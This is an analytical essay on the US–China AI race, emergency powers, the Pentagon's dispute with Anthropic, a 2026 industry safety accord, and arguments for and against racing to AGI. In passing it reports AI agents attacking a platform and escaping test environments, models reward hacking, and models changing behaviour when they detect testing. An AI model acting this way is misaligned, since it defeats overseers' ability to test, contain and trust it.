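The declaration covered oil, gas, coal, uranium, hydropower and several other sources, but left out wind and solar. Solar farms are among the quickest power plants to build, so leaving them out was an odd response to a desperate shortage of electricity. A shortage may well have been coming, but the choice of remedies suggests the emergency was also a convenient way to get an energy policy Trump already wanted.

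Even without the declaration, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power plants to run during a shortage. In May 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used it to keep open a Michigan coal plant that its owner was about to close. Orders that conflict with environmental rules can last up to 90 days, and he kept renewing this one. Grid operators had normally sought these orders for storms and heatwaves. Demand from data centres will grow for years, so an emergency order used to meet it becomes a standing policy, renewed every 90 days.

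### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use compulsion against Anthropic, an AI company with a defence contract worth up to $200 million. The armed forces were using its Claude models on classified networks, and the Pentagon wanted the right to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

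In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a few days to comply. Otherwise it could lose the contract, and he would either invoke the DPA to make it cooperate or label it a "supply chain risk", a category meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as essential and the other as a danger to national security.

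Anthropic didn't give in, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Hegseth did not invoke the DPA. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, issued a preliminary ruling that blocked Trump's instruction and one version of the label. She found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other version while it considered the case.

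So no court had to decide whether the DPA can force a developer to remove restrictions from a model. The Act clearly lets the government have its orders filled before other customers' when it wants something a company already sells. Lawyers disagree about whether the government can also demand a product that the company refuses to make. A version of Claude without the two restrictions could be described as either kind of product.

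The dispute was over contract terms and had little to do with China or with speed. Hegseth used national-security powers as leverage to try to win it, and other companies presumably noticed. A state that uses its powers this way can get a good deal of control over a frontier developer without owning any of it.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Seven months later, Amodei was at the White House signing an agreement with the same administration. The accord of 29 September 2026 commits each company to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

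- internal controls that monitor what models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and stop them from hacking into systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them again
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure somebody fixes the problems

The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, though Trump has called it "morally binding". The companies accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. On 3 December they agreed on some dates with the administration, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they are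 to have minimum standards for their controls, and they "aim to" hold the board committee's first meeting. A company that misses these dates will face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes it as "a group of advisers". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His deputies are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members, and David Sacks takes part from outside, according to Hindustan Times.

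The Force formally adopted its charter on 15 October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Its report is due 120 days later, around 12 February 2027, and is meant to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. The charter also proposes examining whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. Such a requirement would restore some of the compulsion that Trump removed in January 2025.

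At the time of that first meeting, the leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that they discussed no new laws or rules. There is good reason to want earlier notice. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face over the summer, OpenAI and other companies disclosed more cases of agents breaking out of their test environments. These disclosures often came weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found the cases. In November the Force was still discussing national reporting standards and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks.

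The advisers do have some power through their day jobs. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies, and Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. The Justice Department has also set up its own task force to work with them. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the task force will, among other tasks, organise criminal and civil cases involving AI and recommend which to put first. The task force's stated targets are foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud and other unlawful conduct. It is also supposed to advise on ways to promote AI "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors can punish someone who misuses a model, but the memorandum gives them no new power to make a developer slow down or test more.

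The Force's stated purpose leans the same way. Trump told it to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high" (both quoted in STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026)). Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that the plan lacked a durable strategy and congressional authorisation. For now the plan involves coordination, and compulsory measures are under study.

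### What the state would add to private money

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or very roughly $35 billion in today's money. In its most expensive year it took about 0.4% of American output, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, by the Financial Times's count after their first-quarter results. At that rate, they would spend the Genesis Mission's $5 billion about every two and a half days. The total is about twenty times the cost of the Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation, and a little over 2% of American output. It includes warehouses, data centres abroad and ordinary cloud computing, so the comparison with the Manhattan Project is somewhat unfair, but even half of it would be more than twice that project's peak share of output.

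The case for a crash programme can't rest on a shortage of money. Unlike the atomic bomb, frontier AI already has private investors, and public money might replace some of theirs.

The state could still provide things that money doesn't buy, most obviously permits and power lines. A company can have the cash for a data centre but wait years for a grid connection. A priority rating moves a buyer to the front of the queue for transformers or turbines, but it is of limited use because it doesn't increase the supply, and the buyer who loses a place may be another American AI company. It is also an American legal power, so it doesn't apply to the chip factories in Taiwan.

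Security may be the strongest case for government involvement. A company can hire good guards and engineers, but it can't vet its staff against classified intelligence or find out what a foreign spy agency is planning. The government can also allow rivals to cooperate. Companies that agree to share safety research or delay a release together may worry about antitrust law. The Defense Production Act offers some protection for such agreements if the government sponsors them. A 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats offers similar protection, but it was due to lapse in early December 2026.

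Finally, the state can pay for work that customers won't fund, such as research on controlling systems more capable than those now on sale. This is a good reason for public spending whether or not there is a race or an emergency.

### The case for emergency powers

Advocates of emergency powers can point to a recent success that involved no enemy state. In May 2020 the Trump administration launched Operation Warp Speed to get a Covid-19 vaccine within months, when new vaccines had usually taken years. The government committed well over $10 billion, much of it in orders for vaccines that might not work, so companies could build production lines while trials continued. Officials used the DPA to get scarce supplies to vaccine makers, and the army helped with logistics. Regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December and a second a week later.

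Most of the extra speed came from overlapping steps that companies normally take one after another, while the government carried the financial risk. The vaccines still went through trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. This is the best argument for emergency action, because it shows that a state can hurry without abandoning the main safety test. The programme was much worse at getting people vaccinated. Officials had hoped to reach 20 million people by the end of the year but reached about three million.

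AI differs from vaccines in two ways. Vaccine makers needed someone to guarantee demand, while AI companies already attract unusually large investment. There was also a trusted way to test vaccines, but there is no equally trusted test for whether an advanced AI system is safe. The government therefore has no such test to preserve while it speeds up everything else. A Warp Speed for AI would make more sense if its goal were to develop one.

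The other arguments concern security and coordination. If a rival were about to steal a dangerous model, or if hundreds of AI agents were attacking hospitals, the government would need to act within hours, which is faster than Congress works. Somebody would need the authority to order a data centre to disconnect. The government could use emergency powers to stop AI as easily as to accelerate it, which is presumably why Senator Sanders also wants to call it an emergency. Some people also argue that a state project would be safer than competing companies.

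### The case against

Emergencies bring secrecy, which excludes people who might notice a mistake. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war contracts, asked about an enormous plant in Washington state. The secretary of war asked him to stop, and he did. The plant was for making plutonium, and Truman got a full account of the bomb only after he became president in April 1945. Even Warp Speed had some of this problem, because the government ran billions of dollars in contracts through a private intermediary, which made the terms harder for the public to see. Outside researchers have found AI incidents that companies had not disclosed, and classifying the work would shut out many of those researchers.

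Courts limit emergency powers, but slowly. Trump used a 1977 emergency law to impose tariffs for about a year before the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law did not allow them. By then the government had collected more than $100 billion. Anthropic got its injunction in a month, which is fast for a court, but people who think AI is close to improving itself would consider even a month long enough to matter.

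Emergency powers also tend to outlast the crises that prompted them. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran during the hostage crisis of November 1979. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents were still renewing the emergency more than forty years later. An AI emergency would be even harder to end, because nobody has agreed on what winning means and a government can always say that its rival is catching up. Congress could instead pass a narrow law that lists the permitted actions, requires regular reports and expires unless Congress votes to extend it. That would take longer than issuing a proclamation, but officials have been describing this race since about 2017, so Congress has had time to write such a law.

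## The case for racing, premise by premise

Emergency powers might be worth their costs if losing the race meant living under a hostile dictatorship for good. People who want to race for AGI think it could mean exactly that. In its strongest form, their argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI could give the first state to hold it a decisive strategic advantage.
2. A rival is pursuing this AI and is close.
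3. The rival's victory would be far worse than one's own.
4. The winner can control what it builds.
5. Emergency action by the state raises the chance of winning by more than it raises the dangers.

Premises 1 to 3 together describe a threat, and an advocate doesn't have to be certain of them. Even a modest chance of a terrible threat is a good reason to act, which is why Roosevelt was right to pursue the bomb in 1941. Premises 4 and 5 need firmer support because they are claims that racing would help. Someone with a 10% chance of having a fatal disease may sensibly want treatment, but would be foolish to choose one that has a 10% chance of working and could itself be fatal.

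### Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" addresses all five premises. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that a couple of years' lead on superintelligence would mean "complete dominance", and that a few months might be enough if AI improves itself quickly. He expects China to start racing once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", and thinks it could then compete by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. If America and its allies lose, he writes, "we risk it all".

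Aschenbrenner (2024) acknowledges that controlling AI much smarter than people is "an unsolved technical problem", though he thinks researchers can solve it. He also expected emergency action, with the government running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

Dario Amodei made a gentler case in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024). He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would scale up AI quickly and keep advanced chips away from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes his hope that democracies could turn their superiority in AI "into a durable advantage". He thought this might at best lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy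 seemed to have no serious rival left.

Amodei's strategy needs only a weaker version of premise 1, since a durable advantage can fall well short of world domination. It doesn't need an emergency either. His company, Anthropic, has since described two scenarios for 2028, the year by which it expects AI systems capable of transforming the world. In the better one, the United States has tightened its export controls and kept its lead in computing power, so that democracies set the rules. A government can tighten export controls without declaring an emergency or taking over a laboratory.

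### How a lead could become dominance

The case for decisive advantage starts with AI that does AI research. Amadori and colleagues describe the theory that once AI systems do most of this research, the gap between the leader and everyone else can only grow.

A small lead becomes enormous only if AI progress keeps accelerating and the follower can't copy the leader's advances. Suppose, as a simplification, that a single number measures AI capability. If that number doubles every year, a developer six months ahead stays about 1.4 times as capable as its follower. If AI researchers speed up the work until capability doubles every month, the same six months makes the leader 64 times as capable.

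Some people at AI companies have expected this for years. An Anthropic pitch to investors, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Now, at the end of 2026, the chairmen of a House committee describe freely downloadable Chinese models as nearly as good as the best. The prediction looks wrong so far, although its defenders could say that AI has not yet taken over enough of the research.

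Next, the leader would have to turn better AI into military power. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists making a century of military progress in less than ten years. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years, and thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive.

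The Gulf War comparison leaves out some of what made the coalition's victory possible. The coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war, and it already had its better weapons in the field with trained crews. The military scholar Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the technology was so devastating partly because Iraqi units made basic mistakes. A superintelligence might design a better tank in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build thousands of them. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build them and that the leader's economy might grow by tens of percent a year. That may be right eventually, but such a buildup would take far longer than a few months.

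Cyberattacks don't need factories, so they are the more plausible way to turn a short lead into dominance. Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hacking alone might shut down a military with older technology. But *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that cyberattacks have rarely had much impact, even in wars involving countries that are very good at them. People planned those attacks, though, so they may be a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do.

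Unlike Iraq, China also has nuclear weapons. To dominate China, the United States would have to neutralise them, and Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably do even this. In his scenario, better sensors would find the quietest submarines, and swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage missiles on the ground. Robot factories would then build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

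### Would the deterrent survive?

The political scientist James Fearon doubts it in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he argues that countermeasures could thwart such attacks and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

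A first strike to disarm China might be too risky to attempt. China has roughly 600 nuclear warheads, and an attack that destroyed 99% of them would leave six, enough to kill millions of people. The attacker has to find nearly everything at once, while the defender can build decoys, move its launchers more often or put more missiles at sea. The attacker also can't rehearse against the real target, so a president would have to risk several American cities on a plan that nobody had tried.

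Aschenbrenner would presumably rely on missile defence to stop the last six. But a shield of that size would take time to build, and the rival would notice and respond. Rendall and colleagues reply more generally by comparing people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against assuming that nuclear weapons will always deter. But if we understand superintelligence as poorly as gorillas understand humans, Aschenbrenner also has no grounds for saying that the conflict "would simply be no contest".

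Fearon's objection makes a disarming strike soon after a breakthrough look unlikely but not impossible, and an advocate of racing needs only a modest probability of such a strike.

### Would the lead survive?

Even if a large lead would bring dominance, a rival might steal that lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of AI security on which only a developer at level 5 could keep out the most determined foreign intelligence services. In mid-2025 they reported that AI companies were generally at level 2 or 3 and were very unlikely to reach level 4 or 5 with a few months of quick fixes. A rival might not have to break in, because it can ask the leading model a great many questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation.

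Aschenbrenner mostly agrees with his critics about how vulnerable American laboratories are to espionage. He thinks Chinese spies could get into them almost at will, and that the crucial algorithmic ideas are simple enough to pass on in an hour-long call, so he wants the government to lock the laboratories down. He and his critics disagree about whether anyone will fix security in time.

A thief would also need chips. If the United States had ten times China's computing power, it could run ten times as many copies of the same stolen AI researcher. This is a good reply to the espionage objection, and it makes export controls on chips more important to the argument than secrecy. But the reply is incomplete because, as Aschenbrenner warns, a thief who took fewer precautions could still move faster.

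Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a small lead would be enough. They imagine a scale of AI capability on which a country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. A large lead may be hard to open, because each further improvement tends to take more computing power and data than the last, while followers can learn from the leader. But AI systems that discover better algorithms might escape these diminishing returns. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the question open and conclude only that advocates should lower their expectations "modestly".

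Most of these objections have the same answer, which is that AI might improve itself so quickly that thieves, factories and countermeasures couldn't keep up. But such an intelligence explosion would also give the leader very little time to check that its AI was still doing what the leader wanted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a decisive advantage has to belong to somebody, so if the AI escapes control, no country has one. A faster explosion would therefore strengthen the case for premise 1 but weaken the case for premise 4.

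### Whose victory would be worse

Every dictator so far has depended on soldiers, who can refuse to fire, and officials, who can plot. The best argument in Aschenbrenner's chapter is that superintelligence could end this dependence. A single leader could command robot soldiers and police that always obeyed, and use loyal AI systems to check every citizen for signs of dissent. Such a dictatorship might never end, whereas past ones eventually did.

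He says he doesn't know what the right values are, and that he prefers democracy because it leaves room for experiment and correcting mistakes. His case therefore doesn't depend on American values being correct. He thinks the Chinese leadership has a frightening record and that no one should have to rely on its good behaviour, though he doesn't claim to know what it intends.

I would be hard to find an American policymaker who disagreed.

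But the same machinery would work just as well in the United States. An American president with a perfectly obedient robot army wouldn't need soldiers' consent either, and neither would the head of the company that built it. Courts, elections and a professional army restrain American leaders largely because people can refuse orders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore list misuse by whoever controls AGI as a separate catastrophic risk, which exists even if the AI does exactly what its owner asks.

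Amodei has come to worry about this too. In January 2026 he published a second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to The Decoder, his central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The next month, his company's dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons reached a crisis point.

The two outcomes are still not equal, because a country with elections and independent judges starts from a much better position than a one-party state. But that advantage shrinks if a single project under one executive controls an AI that can dominate the world, and a crash programme might create such a project.

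### Can the winner control it?

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Developers train frontier models by rewarding behaviour that looks right, because they can't write a goal in directly, and Rendall and colleagues describe how this can fail. A model may find unintended ways to earn the reward, and some models already do so even when they recognise that they are breaking the rules. A model may also behave well in training for reasons that nobody can see, then behave differently in new conditions. Testing offers limited reassurance because frontier models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour.

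Nobody knows how dangerous AI will be. Rendall and colleagues cite Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

The argument for racing fails if the control problem stays unsolved, because an uncontrolled American superintelligence is no better for Americans than an uncontrolled Chinese one. Amadori and colleagues find that people who expect the winner to dominate the world and people who expect AI to wipe out humanity largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether people can control it. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, can therefore argue that Amodei's strategy is flawed whatever one's "ethical or geopolitical preferences". Even *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University Press article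 that calls for a wartime philosophy to win the AGI race, warns of existential risks that would remain for any winner.

Advocates reply that racing could help solve the problem, because researchers may need very capable systems to study, and those systems could eventually do much of the alignment research themselves. The argument has some merit, since experiments on a weak model may reveal little about a strong one.

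Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two answers. First, if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of AI before a more powerful one replaces it. Second, much safety research tests whether a system is dangerous, which helps only if the developer is willing to stop when it is. They borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which a developer stays safe as long as its AI is no more capable than its safety methods can handle. When tests show that the AI is about to exceed that limit, the developer has to hold back, and a developer in a close race is the least likely to do so.

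Aschenbrenner's solution is for the United States to build a lead of about two years, so that it could spend some of that time on safety. This makes sense only if the United States would slow down once it was ahead, and he admits that with a lead of two months it almost certainly wouldn't.

### One state project

Premise 5 compares two effects that can easily cancel out. Suppose an emergency programme raises the chance that the United States wins the race from 50% to 70%, but the haste lowers the chance that the winner keeps control of the AI from 60% to 40%. The chance that the United States wins and keeps control then falls from 30% to 28%, and the chance that nobody controls the AI rises from 40% to 60%. These numbers are invented, but anyone who favours a crash programme needs a reason to think the real ones are better.

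The best argument for a single state project is that it might be safer than several companies in a hurry. Today OpenAI can't pause for long without worrying about Anthropic and Google. If the government combined their leading teams and chips, nobody would lose customers by stopping to run another test. The project would have a clear chain of command, and its head could use part of the lead for safety work.

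A government project could also have better security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what such a project would involve, claims that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". The government is better than the laboratories at vetting staff and tracking foreign spies, which would matter a great deal if espionage could erase an American lead.

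One objection is that a single project would put the most powerful technology in the world under one authority, the same concentration of power that makes a dictator's victory so frightening. Competition between companies makes safety harder, but it prevents any one of them from gaining a monopoly. A single project would also bring the secrecy that makes emergency programmes hard to supervise.

Combining the companies might not slow anything down. Engineers with every company's chips and ideas could move faster than any one company does now, and a project whose official purpose was to beat China would be under pressure to do so. It would also give spies a single target, and the Chinese government would have good reason to take it as proof that a race was under way.

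The security argument is the strongest of these, but the government doesn't need to own the laboratories to act on it. It could make strict security a condition of building the most powerful models, share intelligence with the companies and help to vet their staff. Acting on the argument for ending competition between companies would require either a single project or binding rules for all of them, though rules would concentrate power less.

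### The fullest reply

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the main premises for much of their paper and argue that racing is still a mistake, even for a selfish country. They model the choice as a game between two countries, each of which either races or holds back. The scores below are for one of the countries, and higher is better.

| What happens | Advocates' view | After adding the risks of a race | After doubting decisive advantage |
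|---|---|---|---|
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Advocates see this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up with a score of 2 when they could have had 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a mutual race to 1 because of the catastrophic risks. Alignment would address only one of the five risks they list, and the others include preventive war and a gradual handover of power to AI systems. They also lower the score for racing alone to 3, because the winner may not get a decisive advantage.

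They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing and holding back now both score 3 if the rival holds back, while racing scores 1 and holding back 0 if the rival races. Racing is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so a country that couldn't influence its rival would still choose to race.

Their case therefore also depends on the claim that holding back makes a country's rival less likely to race. They give good reasons for this. Racing frightens the other side, and a country that isn't racing can still offer agreements, insist on inspections and threaten penalties. On the scores in the table, holding back is the better choice if it cuts the rival's chance of racing by more than a third, for example from 90% to below 60%. They warn against putting much weight on the exact numbers, so the one-third is only an illustration,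 but their case still requires some reduction.

They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think this case is unrealistic, and argue that in 2025 there was no race to AGI yet. Omitting it still leaves a large gap, because it is the case advocates of racing worry about most. They also set aside the possibility that a mutual race is worse than letting the rival win, which could be true if a mutual race made human extinction much more likely. In that case a country should hold back even if its rival is certain to race.

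Critics of racing spend a lot of time on decisive advantage, but it remains a reason for alarm unless they can show that it is very unlikely. Whether the winner can control what it builds matters more. If it probably can't, racing is no wiser against a closer or crueller rival. Premise 5 is the next most important, because someone can believe that the threat is real and that AI can be aligned, and still think export controls and better security would do more good than a crash programme. Whether China is really racing matters most for the question of what to do about a rival that nobody can persuade to stop, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open.

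### Winning customers instead

Most of these difficulties don't apply to David Sacks's version of the race, in which the winner is the country whose technology the rest of the world uses. Foreign hospitals, banks and ministries that build their systems on American technology will tend to keep buying it. The United States then earns the revenue, sets many of the technical standards and gains some influence over its customers.

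This would be true even if AI never became much better than it is now, so it doesn't depend on premise 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count it as a race, and remark that there is no such thing as a "GDP race". Sacks's version doesn't require treating AI as an emergency either, because American companies already want to sell to as many people as possible.

The economic argument can still be about power. OpenAI observes in a 2026 paper on international security that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often shaped the balance of power more than particular weapons. The marine chronometer, a clock that let ships work out their longitude, was meant for trade but transformed naval warfare. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) calls the contest a "diffusion marathon", in which a country gains by using AI widely, and says Washington is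 training for a sprint. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five separate races with China, including one to bring AI into the economy and one to shape the global market for it.

The weak point in Sacks's argument is that customers may be less loyal than he hopes. Replacing a data centre full of chips is expensive, but a company can often switch models fairly easily, and cheap Chinese models give it a reason to.

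The economic argument and the argument for racing to AGI also recommend opposite policies on exports. If the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world, selling advanced chips abroad is reckless because they might help a rival build it. But refusing to sell them is a losing strategy if the winner is whoever has the most customers. The Trump administration scrapped a Biden-era rule limiting chip exports two days before it was due to take effect, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) notes that the United States now describes the race as economic and technological. Winning that race is a reasonable goal, but it gives the government no reason to treat AI as a wartime emergency.

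## Whether China is running the same race

The argument for racing to AGI works only if a rival wants AGI and is close to building it. Nearly everyone who makes the argument has China in mind. Chinese leaders want their country to be strong in AI, but that could mean anything from selling more robots to building a superintelligence. It helps to look separately at what they say, what Chinese officials and companies do, and how good Chinese models are.

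### What Chinese leaders say they want

China's main AI strategy is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council published in August 2025. The translator David Cowhig (2026) describes it in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* as an umbrella plan for spreading AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. According to Transformer, the text never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the magazine that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years, and that AI+ fits this pattern.

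The absence of the term "AGI" is weaker evidence than it seems. The science part of AI+ includes automated research and engineering, which should matter more than the label to anyone who expects AI to speed up its own improvement.

Chinese leaders sometimes use the term AGI. The Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials, called for attention to it in April 2023. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the government promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes the cautious wording as a sign that Beijing hasn't committed itself to any approach. The Chinese term also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds more like a useful tool than the goal of a race. American Affairs notes that the plan also mentions embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical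 world. Some leading Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body.

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should exploit its system for "mobilizing resources nationwide" to develop AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). An American advocate of a crash programme could fairly ask why Washington shouldn't do the same. But Xi tied this mobilisation to self-reliance and "application-oriented development", so the stated goal was to put AI to use and stop depending on foreign suppliers.

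In July 2026, Xi Jinping gave what ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* calls his most substantive speech on AI yet, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. "We should ensure that AI is always under human control," he said, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. He then objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint about American limits on chip sales.

Chinese regulators have described loss of control in terms similar to those in American safety papers. In the 2025 version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, the cyberspace regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources, copy itself and end up "competing with humanity for control". In its 14 September 2026 update, the regulator added that AI is increasingly able to carry out tasks for people, act in the physical world and deceive.

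The day before that update, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a long article on AI and national security. In Cowhig's translation, he calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and repeats Xi's call to mobilise resources nationwide. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) finds that he sees the risks mainly as matters of political control, technological sovereignty and foreign threats. He worries most about "hostile forces" using deepfakes and bots to turn people against the party. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) adds espionage, data protection and military affairs to his concerns. According to Dima's *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* (2026), a Romanian article that draws on the Guardian, he also named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as new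 threats to China's cybersecurity.

Chen clearly thinks there is a contest. His job is to find threats, just as the US Air Force's job was to worry about Soviet missiles, so his article probably makes China sound more alarmed than its economic planners are. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

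The day after Chen's article appeared, a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering" and a Cold War tactic for holding back a rival. China's official position is therefore that AI could one day escape human control, but that Americans who say so now have an ulterior motive. The suspicion has some basis, since two days earlier Amodei had asked his own industry to slow down while arguing that the United States should keep slowing China as well.

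These statements strongly support the competition claim, but they are poor evidence that Chinese leaders expect one country to reach AGI first and dominate the others.

### What officials and companies do

Chinese companies spend far less on AI than American ones. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Transformer reported that Zhipu, one of the most ambitious Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion, while OpenAI had received $13 billion from Microsoft.

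Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that China is running several different races. Its policymakers and most of its industry concentrate on making models efficient, getting people to use them, and building AI into physical products. They are doing well at this. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users, and Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 700 million downloads, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

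But Chan says this focus comes partly from constraints. A company that can't buy enough advanced chips will naturally focus on efficiency. If Chinese developers could buy as many as they liked, some might spend the way OpenAI does, so their present behaviour doesn't tell us what they would do with more computing power.

Transformer also points out that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led AGI project. This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, at least for now, but weaker evidence against a race, because Washington hasn't centralised computing power either. American companies are competing for AGI with their own chips and their investors' money, and Chinese companies could do the same.

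Some Chinese AI companies say they are trying to build AGI. The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu have both described their mission as reaching AGI by scaling up language models, according to American Affairs. Semafor reports that DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of every department to become a "driving force" in developing AGI, and that Zhipu plans to fund its AGI work through a domestic stock listing. In July 2026, Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company would spend the next two years on AI that can improve itself, which he called the "Touch High Project". He also promised to invest in "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for understanding how AI makes decisions. Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion in total not long before, so either it gives this work very high priority or the promise is a loose one.

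An American breakthrough can also prompt the Chinese government to act. When Anthropic released Mythos, a model that finds security flaws automatically, Beijing was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August Zhipu, which calls itself Z.AI abroad, announced that it had matched Mythos. This is the clearest case of the state asking for a particular frontier capability, and it seems to have been motivated by fear of what the American model could do to Chinese computers.

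China's strongest state support goes to chips. The Review Commission described huge semiconductor funds, and Amadori and colleagues cite 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) that the state-owned Bank of China has announced for the AI industry. In late 2025, Reuters reported that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Turning down faster foreign chips makes more sense for a government that expects a long rivalry and thinks the United States may cut off its supply than for one that expects AGI within two years.

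### How close Chinese models are

In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that Chinese models had trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Every model at the frontier during that period was American. Epoch measured the gap with an index that combines results from many tests.

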